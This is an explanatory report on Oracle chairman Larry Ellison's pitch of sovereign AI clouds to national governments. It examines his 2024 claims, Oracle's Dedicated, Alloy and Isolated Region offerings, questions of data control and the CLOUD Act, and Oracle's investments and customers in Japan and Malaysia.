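# Larry Ellison's pitch of sovereign AI clouds to national governments

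## What Ellison offers national governments

Larry Ellison, Oracle's co-founder, chairman and chief technology officer, has argued since March 2024 that nearly every government will want its own cloud, inside its borders, for public services and AI. In cloud computing, customers run programs and store data on a provider's machines and pay for what they use. Oracle, an American software company, built its reputation on databases, the programs in which banks, hospitals and ministries keep their records, and now also rents out computing through Oracle Cloud Infrastructure (OCI). It has pledged billions of dollars for data centres in countries including Japan and Malaysia.

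This is usually called a sovereign cloud, meaning cloud computing in which a state or organisation keeps specified control over where data sit, who runs the machines and which law applies. A provider can grant one kind of control and withhold the others, and sellers tend to be vague about which they are offering. A week after Ellison first made the forecast, Oracle and the chip maker Nvidia announced a joint offer of "sovereign AI", a term for AI models and the computers that run them under a country's own control (or, in weaker uses, just inside its borders). The companies promised customers "greater control over operations, location, and security" but did not say how much greater.

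### The call of 11 March 2024

On its quarterly earnings call, Oracle reported $5.1 billion in cloud revenue, out of $13.3 billion in total revenue, and said its cloud infrastructure revenue had grown 49% in a year. Kirk Materne, an analyst at Evercore ISI, asked about demand in countries that care about data sovereignty. Ellison replied that "pretty much every government, is going to want a sovereign cloud", along with its own dedicated region, meaning a data centre or a group of them in one area. He said each country would need at least two regions, so that one could take over if disaster struck the other. He added that Oracle was starting to win whole countries as customers and was negotiating with several national governments, which he did not name.

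Both transcripts of the call contain errors. Oracle's edited *Earnings Call Transcript* (2024) omits the hedge "pretty much" and has Ellison telling analysts that Oracle "can't deliver" regions to medium-sized countries. A machine-made transcript has "can deliver", the only reading that fits the rest of his answer, but it attributes some of Ellison's lines to Safra Catz, then Oracle's chief executive. *Oracle Q3 2024*, a report in the trade magazine CRN, confirms that Ellison made the most important of these statements, namely that Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Google do not compete for this business and Oracle is alone in it.

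Taken broadly, that claim is wrong. According to a CNBC report on the call, reposted by Newsio, Microsoft and Amazon fought a long battle over a US defence cloud contract, then shared its $9 billion successor with Google and Oracle in 2022. The same rivals have pursued government work in Japan. Ellison probably meant the narrower claim Catz had made earlier on the call, that only Oracle would install a complete cloud, with all its services, for a single customer. That claim covers only one product, and a government that wants control of its data may have other ways to get it.

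Ellison also predicted that Oracle would eventually have more data centres and cloud regions than all its large rivals combined. Catz counted the two kinds of region that Oracle installs for customers and partners: 13 were in operation, 18 were under construction and five were newly signed. These totals are a poor measure of computing capacity, since a region can be just a few cabinets of servers.

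### "Government in a box"

Ellison gave his fullest account of what a state would get when he answered the last question, from Brad Zelnick of Deutsche Bank. Zelnick had heard from one of Oracle's partner firms about a product the partner called "government in a box", which would include everything needed to run a country's digital operations. Oracle was supposedly building it with Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, and with what Zelnick called the Tony Blair project. He presumably meant the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, which the former British prime minister founded and which advises governments. Ellison did not use the phrase or mention Blair, but he listed what Oracle was selling to governments.

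Ellison began his pitch to governments with health. He said Oracle, which owns the hospital records company Cerner, was automating Serbia's healthcare, and he spoke of putting rural hospitals online and automating vaccination programmes. Earlier in the call he had described Oracle's new software for clinics, which listens to a consultation, drafts the prescriptions and notes, and updates the patient's record.

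For rural internet, Starlink would connect remote schools and hospitals, and Oracle's cloud regions in the country would carry their traffic to the wider network. Ellison said Oracle had already done this cheaply in Kenya and Rwanda. For farming, he offers a national map, made with SpaceX and AI, that shows what each farm grows, which fields lack nitrogen or water, and what the farmer should do about it. A ministry could use the map to forecast harvests and markets and to plan transport. Ellison mentioned procurement, accounting and recruitment only briefly, since Oracle has sold such software for years.

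It is hard to tell how much of this existed in March 2024. Ellison mixed what Oracle "can" do with what it had done, and he gave no contract, ministry or number of users for the African projects or the farm maps. CNBC's report places the farm maps in Kenya and Rwanda, but Ellison names no country for them in the transcript, and Oracle did not answer CNBC's request for more information. Each application moves another set of state records onto Oracle's machines. A year later in Dubai, Ellison urged governments to bring such data together for AI models to use, according to World Governments Summit's *Oracle CTO national data must be unified in sovereign data centres*.

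### Serbia and Albania

Ellison gave Serbia as an example, saying it was standardising on Oracle's regions for its national government. Oracle opened a region in Kragujevac in May 2023, with the prime minister in attendance. Oracle (2023) described it then as serving private and public organisations, and quoted the head of the telephone company Telekom Srbija on the firm's plans to use it. Serbian ministries may rely on the region heavily, but the state shares it with businesses, so it is not the government-only region described in the forecast.

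Ellison also cited Serbia as a country that had needed eight years to harmonise its laws "to be able to join the EU". He did not say which eight years, and Serbia has not joined. Candidate countries negotiate in chapters, each covering one policy area, which the EU opens in groups called clusters. Popović (2026), in *How can Serbia revive its EU accession talks?*, reports that Serbia has opened no cluster in almost five years and that the European Commission found backsliding in four areas in its latest review. In July, eight member states opposed opening the next cluster, according to Euronews' *Eight EU countries oppose opening next accession cluster for Serbia* (2026). A student-led movement won Serbia's election in October 2026, which has raised hopes in Brussels, but membership still looks several years away, as the Lithuanian news site Lrytas reported in *Briuselis suteikė naujų vilčių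 dėl Serbijos stojimo derybų atgaivinimo* (2026).

The reasons for Serbia's delay bear on what Ellison promised Albania, because an AI model can compare two statutes quickly but cannot supply independent prosecutors. Serbia has to meet 91 benchmarks on the courts, corruption and basic freedoms before it can provisionally close any further chapter. Srđan Majstorović, who chairs the board of the European Policy Centre, told Popović that political interference and unqualified hiring had worn away expertise in Serbia's ministries, courts and prosecutors' offices over 14 years.

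Ellison said that Albania faced the same task as Serbia, but that generative AI could read all of Albanian law and bring it into line with EU law in 18 months to two years. Counted from the call, that period ended between September 2025 and March 2026. By October 2026, Albania had opened all 33 of its negotiating chapters and provisionally closed four, according to The Brussels Times' *Albania edges closer to EU membership with key policy chapter closed* (2026). Lrytas reports that the European Commission now thinks Albania could join in 2029.

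This does not quite refute Ellison, because closing a negotiating chapter takes more than rewriting laws, and the drafting could be well ahead of the negotiations. Albania is also one of four candidates whose talks advanced at an unprecedented pace, according to The Brussels Times' *EU candidates accelerate, but stark contrasts persist in accession progress* (2026), though nobody has shown how much of that speed comes from AI. According to CE Report's *AI to fast-track Albania's EU Integration, says Rama*, Prime Minister Edi Rama describes a system that drafts Albanian versions of EU rules and identifies where existing law differs from them, and he hopes Albania will join faster than Croatia, which took seven years.

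Oracle's role in the project is also unclear. Three months before Ellison's call, Semafor's *ChatGPT could help a country get into the EU* (2023) reported that Albania would work with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, to translate EU measures and identify the changes that Albanian law needed. The EU's Institute for Security Studies (EUISS) reports that Albania's information agency issued a €2.6 million tender for this kind of work in 2023. In remarks published by the Albanian Government, Rama recalls contacting Mira Murati, an Albanian-born executive then at OpenAI, soon after ChatGPT came out. In Periskopi's *Rama* (2025), the prime minister credits Murati's team and Microsoft. Oracle may have supplied machines or software without public credit. Still, Ellison presented the project as something "we do", while Rama thanked others, including a company that Ellison had just said was not in this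 business.

### The forms Oracle sells

Oracle sells governments several arrangements under the heading of sovereignty, and they differ widely in how much control Oracle hands over. The ordinary arrangement is a public region, which Oracle runs for any paying customer. In a Dedicated Region, Oracle installs and runs a full cloud in a data centre that the customer chooses and controls (*Dedicated Region Overview*). With Alloy, Oracle provides the same platform to a partner company, which houses it, brands it, sets the prices and resells it. The Isolated Region is for classified and other very sensitive work and is air-gapped, with no connection to the internet. According to its datasheet (Oracle, 2026), staff from the customer or a trusted partner run it. On its product page, Oracle also offers to run one itself, using locally hired staff with security clearances, and names Singapore's armed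 forces as a customer.

| Form | Who owns or controls the building | Who operates the system | Who shares it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public region | Oracle or its landlord | Oracle | Any paying customer |
| Dedicated Region | The customer | Oracle | One organisation and its departments |
| Alloy | The partner company | Oracle runs the platform; the partner runs sales and customer support | The partner's customers (a variant reserves a region for one of them) |
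| Isolated Region | The customer | The customer's or a partner's staff, or Oracle | One customer, often a defence or intelligence body |

A Dedicated Region depends on Oracle even though it sits in the customer's own building. According to Oracle's *OCI Dedicated Region FAQ*, Oracle owns the computers and network equipment and works on them in its own secure area within the site. Both Dedicated Region and Alloy require a permanent internet link because Oracle monitors and manages the region remotely. The customer may put its own firewall on that link, but it must let Oracle's management traffic through without restriction and apply any change to Oracle's list of allowed addresses within 72 hours.

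An Isolated Region cuts that link, so the customer has to staff the site. Oracle estimates that this takes about 50 trained people at first. Oracle still writes the software updates and delivers them as packages for the staff to install.

### Why Oracle can build small

Ellison's forecast makes commercial sense only if a country the size of Serbia can afford a region. In the edited transcript, he says this is possible because Oracle's data centres are identical except for scale. Oracle designs them once and never customises them. The operating system and the database are highly automated, so another region adds little to the wage bill. Dedicated Region, Alloy and Isolated Region can each start with just three racks, the tall cabinets that hold servers, and a Dedicated Region can later grow past 450. At the largest scale, Ellison described a data centre in Salt Lake City that could hold eight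 Boeing 747s parked nose to tail.

The reasoning is sound but incomplete. If all regions share one design and the same software, the cost of adding another is mostly hardware and a place to put it. But Ellison gave no price for a region, and Oracle saves money on a Dedicated Region partly by passing costs to the customer. Oracle's *Dedicated Cloud Build Readiness* makes the customer responsible for space, power, cooling and physical security. On the call, Ellison named the structure, electricity and communications links as the slow part of any data centre, so a government that orders a Dedicated Region must provide much of the hardest part itself. It also commits to five years of spending.

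Three racks may be enough for a ministry's databases, but AI is more demanding. In the overview, Oracle advises customers who want AI chips in a Dedicated Region to check first that the site has enough power and cooling. An Isolated Region has a staff of 50, which suggests that "automated" partly means Oracle's engineers do the work remotely for many regions at once. Sharing engineers this way makes a small region cheap, but it also keeps Oracle involved in running it.

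### Five questions of control

In CNBC's report, Tapan Parikh of Cornell University raised the general concern that governments expose their citizens' data when they buy from foreign vendors, and that some have little capacity to oversee what they buy. Whether a "sovereign" cloud deserves the name depends on the answers to five questions.

1. **Where are the data?** Data residency, the requirement that data stay in the country, is the easiest kind of control to sell and to verify. It has to cover the backup too. Oracle advises at least 50 to 100 miles between a Dedicated Region and its reserve site, so a small country may struggle to keep both at home.

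2. **Who operates it?** Whoever administers the machines can usually do more with them than whoever owns the building. In a Dedicated Region the administrator is Oracle.

3. **Who holds the encryption keys?** Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the key can read them. Oracle encrypts data by default in an Isolated Region, but that protects a government from its own supplier only if the supplier has no way to use the keys.

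4. **Whose law reaches it?** Oracle is an American company, and under the CLOUD Act of 2018 US authorities can require providers subject to US jurisdiction to hand over data they control, wherever the data sit.

5. **Who can switch it off?** A region that Oracle runs over the internet depends on the link and on Oracle's willingness to keep working. An air-gapped region would carry on without either, at least until it needed an update. Oracle uses a version of this argument to sell the Isolated Region: in the datasheet it warns that countries which rely on an outside public cloud accept "a strategic vulnerability", because their systems fail when someone cuts the connection.

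## Japan: an $8 billion pledge and the question of who controls the cloud

On 17 April 2024, five weeks after Ellison's forecast, Oracle (2024) announced that it planned to invest more than $8 billion in cloud computing and AI infrastructure in Japan over ten years. That is about $0.8 billion a year, or roughly 4% of what Oracle was then earning from its cloud business. The money is for more OCI capacity and for engineers based in Japan, who will support the public regions in Tokyo and Osaka and help run Dedicated Regions and Alloy clouds. Oracle did not say how it would divide the money or how many people it would hire.

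The announcement quotes Toshimitsu Misawa, the president of Oracle Japan, and does not mention Ellison. Misawa promised "a team to support sovereign operations in Japan", which is much less than a state-controlled cloud. A local team would work under Japanese law and could provide support in Japanese, but if Oracle employs its members, they take instructions from Oracle. Oracle also had commercial reasons to invest. According to Silicon UK's *Oracle To Invest More Than $8 Billion In Cloud, AI In Japan*, growth in its cloud infrastructure revenue had slowed, and it was competing hard with Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

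### How the partner clouds work

Alloy lets Oracle sell to Japanese organisations through Japanese companies they already know. Three large firms have adopted it: Nomura Research Institute (NRI), which runs software for banks and brokers; Fujitsu, an IT company; and SoftBank, a telecoms company. NRI first installed a Dedicated Region in its own data centre and later added Alloy.

The day after Oracle's pledge, Fujitsu (2024) said it would run Alloy "independently in its data centers in Japan", offering more than 100 Oracle services to businesses and the public sector. It would also decide when to install updates, so that an automatic update could not disable a customer's system.

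This goes further than Alloy's usual division of work, in which Oracle manages the platform remotely. Fujitsu mentions "additional control over its operations", so it may have negotiated better terms than the standard ones, but it has not published its terms. Control over the timing of updates is useful because a bank can test a change before it goes live. But Oracle still writes the updates, and Fujitsu can only install or delay them.

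One large customer of Fujitsu's sovereign cloud is Zenkyoren, the insurance federation of Japan's farm cooperatives. Fujitsu began building the federation's new system on 17 August 2026, according to クラウド Watch's *富士通、JA共済連の情報系システム基盤にOracle Alloyベースのソブリンクラウドを導入* (2026). Telecompaper's *Zenkyoren selects Fujitsu sovereign cloud and Oracle Analytics Cloud* reports that about 45,000 employees use Zenkyoren's information systems every day. This is a serious commercial test of Fujitsu's cloud, although a farm insurer has less to fear from a foreign government than a ministry does.

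SoftBank came later, with plans to open its Alloy cloud in eastern Japan in April 2026 and in western Japan that October (SoftBank, 2025). The eastern site opened on schedule, according to SoftBank (2026), which still expected to open the western site in October. It is unclear whether it did.

SoftBank says it deploys and manages the cloud itself. It planned to begin adding services in June 2026 that use Sarashina, a large language model its subsidiary SB Intuitions built for Japanese. Companies and local governments could use these services to proofread text, draft reports or help with programming. Sarashina is closer to sovereign AI in the strong sense than an American model hosted in Japan would be, because a Japanese company owns it and could in principle move it to other machines. The services around the model would be harder to move, since SoftBank is developing them partly with Oracle's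 AI tools.

When Fujitsu and SoftBank announced their clouds, neither said what would happen if Oracle withdrew. The machines would still be in Japanese buildings, so existing programs would probably keep running for a while. But a standard Alloy relies on Oracle's remote management. No one else can readily write updates for Oracle's software, so security flaws would accumulate, and the partner would have to repair serious faults without help from the engineers who built the platform.

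Customers would then want to leave, but leaving could take years. In *Oracle*, a report on the company's 2026 conference in Frankfurt, the German journalist Jung questions how easily customers can move once they rely on features only Oracle offers, such as its Autonomous Database. A ministry that buys through Fujitsu would therefore want a contract that guarantees updates for some years after a break, and a tested way to move its records elsewhere.

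### A cloud for state secrets

The partner clouds serve businesses and ordinary public bodies. Each branch of Japan's armed forces keeps classified information on its own offline systems and has never used a commercial cloud for it, according to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank.

That may soon change, partly because of pressure from Washington. President Trump and Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi met in Washington in March 2026. The White House fact sheet on the meeting, *President Donald J. Trump Strengthens U.S.-Japan Alliance* (2026), mentions the subject in a single sentence, which doesn't name a supplier. It says the United States welcomed Japan's commitment to build "a secure and sovereign cloud platform for government data", which would help the two countries share information and plan together.

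The law firm Crowell & Moring thinks the platform is meant for defence and intelligence because the sentence about it appears in the section on defence, near the items on missiles. The firm's paper *Japan's Sovereign Cloud Commitment at the U.S.-Japan Summit* (2026) explains that few Japanese clouds meet the security levels the US requires for its own regulated data. For classified data, it says, a provider needs at least two American approvals: the highest level of FedRAMP, the federal scheme for vetting cloud services, and an authorisation under the Pentagon's own cloud rules. Only a handful of American companies have both.

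"Sovereign" is an awkward word for such a project. Japan wants to control its cloud, but it also has to convince Washington that the cloud is safe enough for American secrets. Both aims require keeping Chinese hackers out, but they conflict when Japan chooses a supplier, because the companies that Washington already trusts are American.

The defence ministry also has a technical reason to consider foreign providers. It wants to run commercial AI on the growing volume of data from satellites and drones, and in practice only the large American companies can meet its performance requirements, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Eyes Use of Cloud Services to Manage Defense Secrets* (2026).

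Japan has more choice for less sensitive work. Ministries and local authorities share an ordinary government cloud that uses Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, according to *ガバメントクラウドでの生成AI活用とガバナンス* by 山本 (2025), the Digital Agency's chief cloud officer. In March 2026 the agency formally added Sakura Internet, the first Japanese provider, for reasons of economic security (Jiji Press, *Sakura Internet Formally Selected as "Govt Cloud" Provider*, 2026). The agency has also begun a trial of Japanese AI models on a Japanese cloud platform (Digital Agency, *Government AI GENAI starts trial use of Domestic Foundation Models*).

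The government wants to do more of this, and in the Cabinet Secretariat's *日本成長戦略* (2026), the national growth strategy of 21 July, it promises to lead the way in adopting domestic clouds and security products so that their makers have early customers. Japan's division of the work is rather backwards, because it is bringing in domestic suppliers for its routine records while considering American ones for its secrets, where foreign control would do the most harm.

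### Oracle's lead, and its rivals

In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that Oracle had pulled ahead of Amazon, Microsoft and Google in the race to supply Japan with an air-gapped government cloud, according to TNW's *Oracle leads the race to build Japan a secret, air-gapped cloud*. The Isolated Region is the Oracle cloud offering that best fits that description. The Japanese government had not decided and could still split the work among several companies.

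TNW attributes Oracle's position to security and to Ellison's close ties to Trump. It gives no example of Trump or his officials pressing Japan to choose Oracle, so it is hard to know how much the ties matter. They could matter quite a lot if the products are otherwise similar. The Taiwanese journalist 吳 (2026) notes in *日本政府推高機密「主權雲端」 借鑑美英戰略應對AI挑戰* that the Pentagon contract all four companies share covers data up to top secret, so American approvals alone may not distinguish them. If the ties did help Oracle, they would also be a reason for Japan to be careful, because a company close to an American president may be less willing to resist him in a dispute with Tokyo.

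The contest in Japan is evidence against Ellison's 2024 claim that Oracle's large rivals did not compete for this business. Australia is further evidence, since Amazon is building a top-secret cloud for the country's ten intelligence agencies. Crowell & Moring put that partnership at a minimum of 2 billion Australian dollars over ten years.

The narrower claim, about installing a complete cloud for a single customer, may be true if "complete" means every service the provider sells. Jung compares Alloy with products from Amazon, Microsoft and Google that also run in a customer's or partner's building, and notes that Oracle sets itself apart by including its full range of business applications. But a defence ministry that wants to store secrets and run AI on them may not care whether accounting software is included.

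As of early December 2026, Japan does not appear to have chosen a supplier. According to 吳, the government plans to reach initial conclusions on procurement, contracts and operation by the end of the year. The defence ministry planned to request money for the preparations in its budget for fiscal 2027, which starts in April. The National Cybersecurity Office is writing the first government-wide standards for classified data in the cloud, due by the end of March 2027, so officials may decide how to buy the cloud before they know what standards it must meet.

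Jiji Press reports that the standards will specify where data must be stored, who may administer the systems and how to control access. These requirements are sensible, but they leave out two of the five questions of control: which country's law applies to the data and who can switch the system off.

### What each kind of cloud would give Japan

The answers to the five questions depend heavily on which product a ministry buys. The table uses Oracle's standard terms where a partner has not published its own, and assumes that Japanese staff run the Isolated Region.

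| Question | Public region in Tokyo or Osaka | Alloy run by Fujitsu | Isolated Region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where are the data? | In Japan, unless the customer copies them elsewhere | In Fujitsu's Japanese data centres | At a site the government chooses |
| Who operates it? | Oracle, with more staff in Japan | Fujitsu runs the site and times the updates; Oracle probably still manages the platform remotely | Japanese staff |
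| Who holds the keys? | Oracle's key service, unless the customer arranges otherwise | Fujitsu's announcement does not say | The government can keep them on site |
| Whose law reaches it? | Japanese and American | Japanese, and American to the extent that Oracle can get at the data | Japanese; American law still binds Oracle as the supplier |
| Who can switch it off? | Oracle | Fujitsu at once; Oracle by ending management or updates | Nobody outside, though the system ages without updates |

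Keeping data in the country is the easy part for Japan. Tokyo and Osaka are about 250 miles apart, so a ministry can store its data in one and its backup in the other.

Control of the encryption keys is harder to assess. SoftBank combines Oracle's key management service with one of its own, which could mean that Oracle cannot unlock a customer's data without SoftBank, or only that SoftBank has added a second layer for some services. SoftBank did not say in its announcement whether any Oracle administrator can ever use a key, which a buyer would need to know.

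An Isolated Region does best on almost every question, but the government has to staff and power it. For customers who can't wait, Oracle (2025) offers a smaller air-gapped system that starts with a single rack and takes six to eight weeks to deliver. It provides basic computing, storage and networking, and the customer can build the full region later. A ministry could use it to test whether its own staff can run such a system before committing to the larger one.

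### The CLOUD Act objection

The most common legal objection to American sovereign clouds is that the CLOUD Act makes the data's location irrelevant.

1. Oracle is an American company, so the Act binds it.
2. The Act covers any data in a provider's "possession, custody, or control".
3. Oracle may control a Japanese customer's data if its administrators, or those of a company it owns, can retrieve them.
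4. An American court could therefore order Oracle to hand over data that have never left Japan, and in some cases forbid it to tell the customer.

The argument has merit, but people often exaggerate it. Even under the Act, American investigators normally need a warrant from a judge, based on evidence of a crime, to read the contents of stored foreign data, and the provider can challenge the warrant. A US prosecutor is unlikely to seek one for the Japanese defence ministry's plans, which Japan may already be sharing with the Pentagon.

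Still, Japan wants to choose what it shares. If it had a trade dispute with Washington, or if American authorities were investigating a Japanese company with records in a government system, a ministry would have to rely on Oracle's lawyers and an American judge to protect its data.

Whether the objection applies depends mainly on the third step, whether Oracle can access the data. Oracle responds to this point by offering local operators, separate legal entities and keys that the customer holds.

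Its most developed example is the EU Sovereign Cloud, with regions in Frankfurt and Madrid. According to Jung, Oracle says that only EU personnel operate it and that it is physically separate from the public Oracle cloud, although it uses the same technology. Oracle has also set up separate EU companies for the service. In Japan, Alloy serves a similar purpose through a partner instead of a subsidiary.

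Local operators make secret access harder. If Oracle managers in Texas ordered an employee in Frankfurt to copy a customer's files, the employee would have to break European law to obey, and might refuse. But the employee still works for the Oracle group. The parent company could face penalties in America for failing to produce the data, so it would have a strong reason to press its subsidiary to cooperate.

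Separate legal entities have the same weakness if Oracle owns them. Even when a subsidiary holds a document, American courts can ask whether the parent has the legal right, or sometimes just the practical ability, to obtain it. A European subsidiary might win that argument, but a customer can't be sure in advance.

Fujitsu is in a stronger position because Oracle does not own it and cannot order it to hand anything over. But if Oracle keeps administrator access through its management link, it may be able to reach the data without asking Fujitsu. The CLOUD Act also applies to any provider under US jurisdiction, whatever its nationality, so a Japanese company with a large American business might receive an order itself.

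Customer-held keys are the best part of Oracle's reply, because without the key Oracle can hand over only encrypted data. The protection depends on where the key is stored. In a common arrangement called "bring your own key", the customer creates the key and places it in the provider's system. 吳 reports that this may not fully prevent the provider from seeing readable data. Keeping the key on the customer's own equipment is safer, because the customer can refuse to release it.

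Even then, most programs have to decrypt data before they can work on them. Encryption therefore protects a government least in the use Ellison is promoting, where an AI model answers questions about a ministry's records. An archive can stay encrypted for years, but records are held in readable form in the memory of the provider's machines while the model processes them. Special chips can shield that memory from administrators, though the customer then has to trust the chips and the software around them.

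An Isolated Region run by Japanese staff comes closest to answering the objection. Oracle would have neither the data nor a connection to them, so a court couldn't make it hand them over. Japan would give up some of that protection if it let Oracle run the region with its own cleared employees, as Oracle has offered. Either way, Japan would still depend on American software, and an American government that wanted leverage could stop Oracle from supplying updates.

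## Malaysia: a $6.5 billion pledge and who uses the capacity

On 2 October 2024, less than six months after its Japanese pledge, Oracle announced plans to invest more than $6.5 billion in a public cloud region in Malaysia (Oracle, 2024). The region would offer over 150 services, including AI agents that look up a customer's own records before answering, and tools to "help keep sovereign AI models within country borders". This is sovereign AI only in the weak sense, since Oracle would run the machines.

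The announcement describes a shared region and does not offer the Malaysian government its own cloud. Dedicated Region and Alloy appear only in the standard list of Oracle's products at the end. Oracle says customers can "achieve AI sovereignty" by following "digital sovereignty frameworks", but it doesn't name one. The 131,072 Nvidia chips in the announcement are the most a customer can order in one cluster, and Oracle did not say how many it would install in Malaysia. The Malaysian technology site SoyaCincau (2024) noted that Oracle gave neither a location nor a timetable.

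Oracle's press release ends with a disclaimer that it is "not a commitment to deliver any material, code, or functionality". Oracle attached the same disclaimer to later pledges in Germany and the Netherlands, so it does not suggest that Oracle planned to back out of Malaysia. Still, the Malaysian government could not use the press release to hold Oracle to the $6.5 billion pledge.

The announcement quotes Garrett Ilg, Oracle's head for Japan and Asia Pacific, rather than Ellison. Ilg called Malaysia "a regional gateway for cloud infrastructure", which suggests that customers in other countries would use the capacity too. He came closer to Ellison's pitch in a Reuters interview, published in Pakistan Today's *Oracle to invest $6.5 billion to set up cloud facilities in Malaysia*. He said Oracle's Malaysian customers, including government agencies, banks, airlines and hotels, would be able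 to use a cloud inside the country.

Zafrul Aziz, then Malaysia's minister of investment, trade and industry, welcomed the pledge. He said it would give Malaysian companies, especially small and medium-sized ones, the technology to compete abroad, and would help the country reach its target of 3,000 "smart factories" by 2030. He also took it as evidence that Malaysia's infrastructure was ready for such investment. He said nothing about state records or who would control them. Amazon had promised Malaysia $6.2 billion a few weeks earlier, and Microsoft and Google had also promised billions, according to Lim (2024), in *Malaysia bags another cloud deal from U.S. Big Tech*.

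### The region in Kulai

Oracle opened a cloud region in Kulai, a town in the southern state of Johor, on 2 February 2026, 16 months after the pledge (Oracle, *New Region in Kulai, Malaysia*, 2026). Its official name, Malaysia West 2, suggests that Oracle has built or planned a Malaysia West 1. Oracle does not appear to have announced one, and in April 2026 it still referred to "the Oracle Cloud Malaysia Region" in the singular (Oracle, 2026).

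Ellison had said every country would need at least two. If Kulai is Oracle's only public region in Malaysia, a ministry that wants its backup in another one has to send it abroad, perhaps to Singapore, where Oracle has two. If the records may not leave Malaysia, the ministry has to keep the backup in its own data centre or with another provider.

Oracle does not appear to have published how much of the $6.5 billion it has spent. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *DayOne Nusajaya* that one large Johor campus, with 473 megawatts (MW) of computing equipment, cost $17.9 billion. At that rate, $6.5 billion would pay for roughly 170 MW. The real figure could be quite different, partly because Oracle rents data centres from developers (Ontiveros, Patel and Nishball, 2025, *How Oracle Is Winning the AI Compute Market*), so some of the pledge may be rent.

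### ByteDance in Johor

Ontiveros, Patel and Nishball of SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells estimates of data centre capacity, argue that Oracle's business with ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, "triggered the rise of Johor" as the world's second-largest AI hub. American rules stop Chinese companies from buying the most advanced Nvidia chips, but in 2025 those companies could still legally rent them abroad. ByteDance was the largest customer of DayOne, a developer that can build a data centre in under a year, and Oracle was the second largest. SemiAnalysis expected the biggest site it links to Oracle and ByteDance to reach 600 to 700 MW within a year.

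The analysis is well informed, but it is least certain about who uses Oracle's chips, which matters most here. Ontiveros and colleagues write that it is "widely believed" that ByteDance gets most of Oracle's AI chips in Southeast Asia, but they cite no contract or company statement. The claim that Oracle and ByteDance caused the boom is also hard to prove. Nikkei Asia's *Malaysia's data center boom* attributes Johor's appeal to its closeness to Singapore, and Fortune (2025) lists Nvidia, Microsoft and Google's parent company among other companies that announced large investments there.

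Other reports also suggest that ByteDance uses Oracle's capacity in Malaysia. Nikkei Asia found that both companies were building large AI facilities at Sedenak Tech Park in Kulai, although this does not prove that one rents from the other. Scott (2026), drawing on the technology news site The Information, says in the *Foreign Policy Journal* that Oracle operates several Malaysian data centres serving ByteDance. The Online Citizen's *ByteDance deploying 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that ByteDance's Malaysian expansion would cost $2.5 billion. This shows strong demand from ByteDance, but not that Oracle supplies the chips.

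ByteDance is probably the largest user of Oracle's AI capacity in Malaysia, but its share is unknown. Satellite images show buildings and cooling equipment, but not who is using the machines inside. Even Epoch AI, which specialises in such analysis, lists the owner of the chips at the Nusajaya campus as unknown.

In October 2026 the Financial Times reported that another Chinese company, Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, would rent about 100,000 AI chips in Oracle's Southeast Asian data centres. The contract would be worth $7 billion over five years, more than Oracle's entire $6.5 billion Malaysian pledge, and Tencent would pay about 30% upfront. Neither company had confirmed the deal (Patrizio, 2026, *Oracle reportedly lands $7B GPU deal for Tencent*), and it is unclear how many of the chips would be in Malaysia.

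A country can therefore host a lot of computing power but be able to use little of it. If ByteDance trains a model in Kulai, Malaysia gets neither the model nor any right to use the machines. Data residency doesn't change this.

### Washington decides who may rent

Oracle dropped the Tencent deal after American officials raised concerns, according to a Financial Times report described in *Oracle cancels $7B Tencent AI chip lease under US pressure, FT reports* (Stan, 2026). Chinese officials had also urged Tencent to use chips made in China.

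On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department went further and restricted this kind of renting in general. Suppliers now need an American licence for any data centre in the world that serves companies headquartered in China with more than a set amount of computing power (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). The threshold equals roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, far fewer than the 36,000 newer chips that ByteDance was reportedly installing. Data centres already serving such customers have 90 days to get a licence. They must also identify their end users, according to Tang (2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*).

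The rule also requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Malaysia and four other countries, but it exempts companies headquartered in the US if they file monthly reports. Oracle can probably keep sending chips to Kulai, but it needs permission to rent many of them to ByteDance. The rule also exempts social media recommendation systems, so ByteDance may be able to keep some capacity for the software that picks TikTok videos.

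ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba are already shifting part of their 2027 budgets from Nvidia chips and computing services to Chinese alternatives, according to four people who spoke to Reuters (2026). *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026) quotes a former manager of a Malaysian data centre project, who said that up to half of the future capacity under contract in Southeast Asia "may not happen". That is one anonymous person's guess, but Mustaffa also quotes a Johor property consultant who expects projects that depend on Chinese customers to struggle to get funding.

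Malaysia responded by telling data centres to obey the American rules (CNA, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). It had good reason to, since the Commerce Department has threatened import restrictions and tighter licensing for countries that tolerate evasion. The US government now has a large say in who may rent advanced computers in Johor, and Malaysian officials help enforce its decisions.

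Unlike the CLOUD Act, which concerns access to data, the new rule restricts use of the machines, so encryption is no defence against it. It does not target Malaysian ministries, which can keep renting from Oracle. But it shows how quickly the US can cut off a group of customers in another country, which is relevant to any government deciding whether to run its services on American chips.

If ByteDance has to leave, Oracle could offer the machines to Malaysian customers. It would more likely look for another large customer, because it owns the capacity and loses money while the chips are idle. Scott reports that 97.9% of Oracle's AI chips were in use in the latest quarter, so it may find one. Replacing a customer as large as ByteDance could still take time.

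### Benefits and costs for Malaysia

The clearest local benefit is data residency. A Malaysian bank or government agency that must keep its records in the country can now use Oracle's public cloud. Oracle also promises that programs will respond quickly because data have less far to travel. That gain is probably small for customers who were already using Oracle's Singapore regions, since Kulai is only a few dozen miles away.

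Oracle gave no estimate of jobs. Google says its $2 billion Malaysian investment will create 26,500 jobs by 2030, according to Lim, but this forecast comes from a company with an interest in having the project welcomed. Data centres need many workers during construction and far fewer afterwards.

Oracle's training offer is more definite. It has agreed with MyDIGITAL Corporation, an agency under Malaysia's digital ministry, to offer free courses to 300,000 students and professionals by 2029. The programme includes more than 200 hours of learning and certification. The technologies Oracle lists are all its own products, so the courses will also produce many workers who know Oracle's cloud better than its rivals'. Some of the skills should transfer to other clouds, but a ministry with Oracle-trained staff would have another reason to stay with Oracle.

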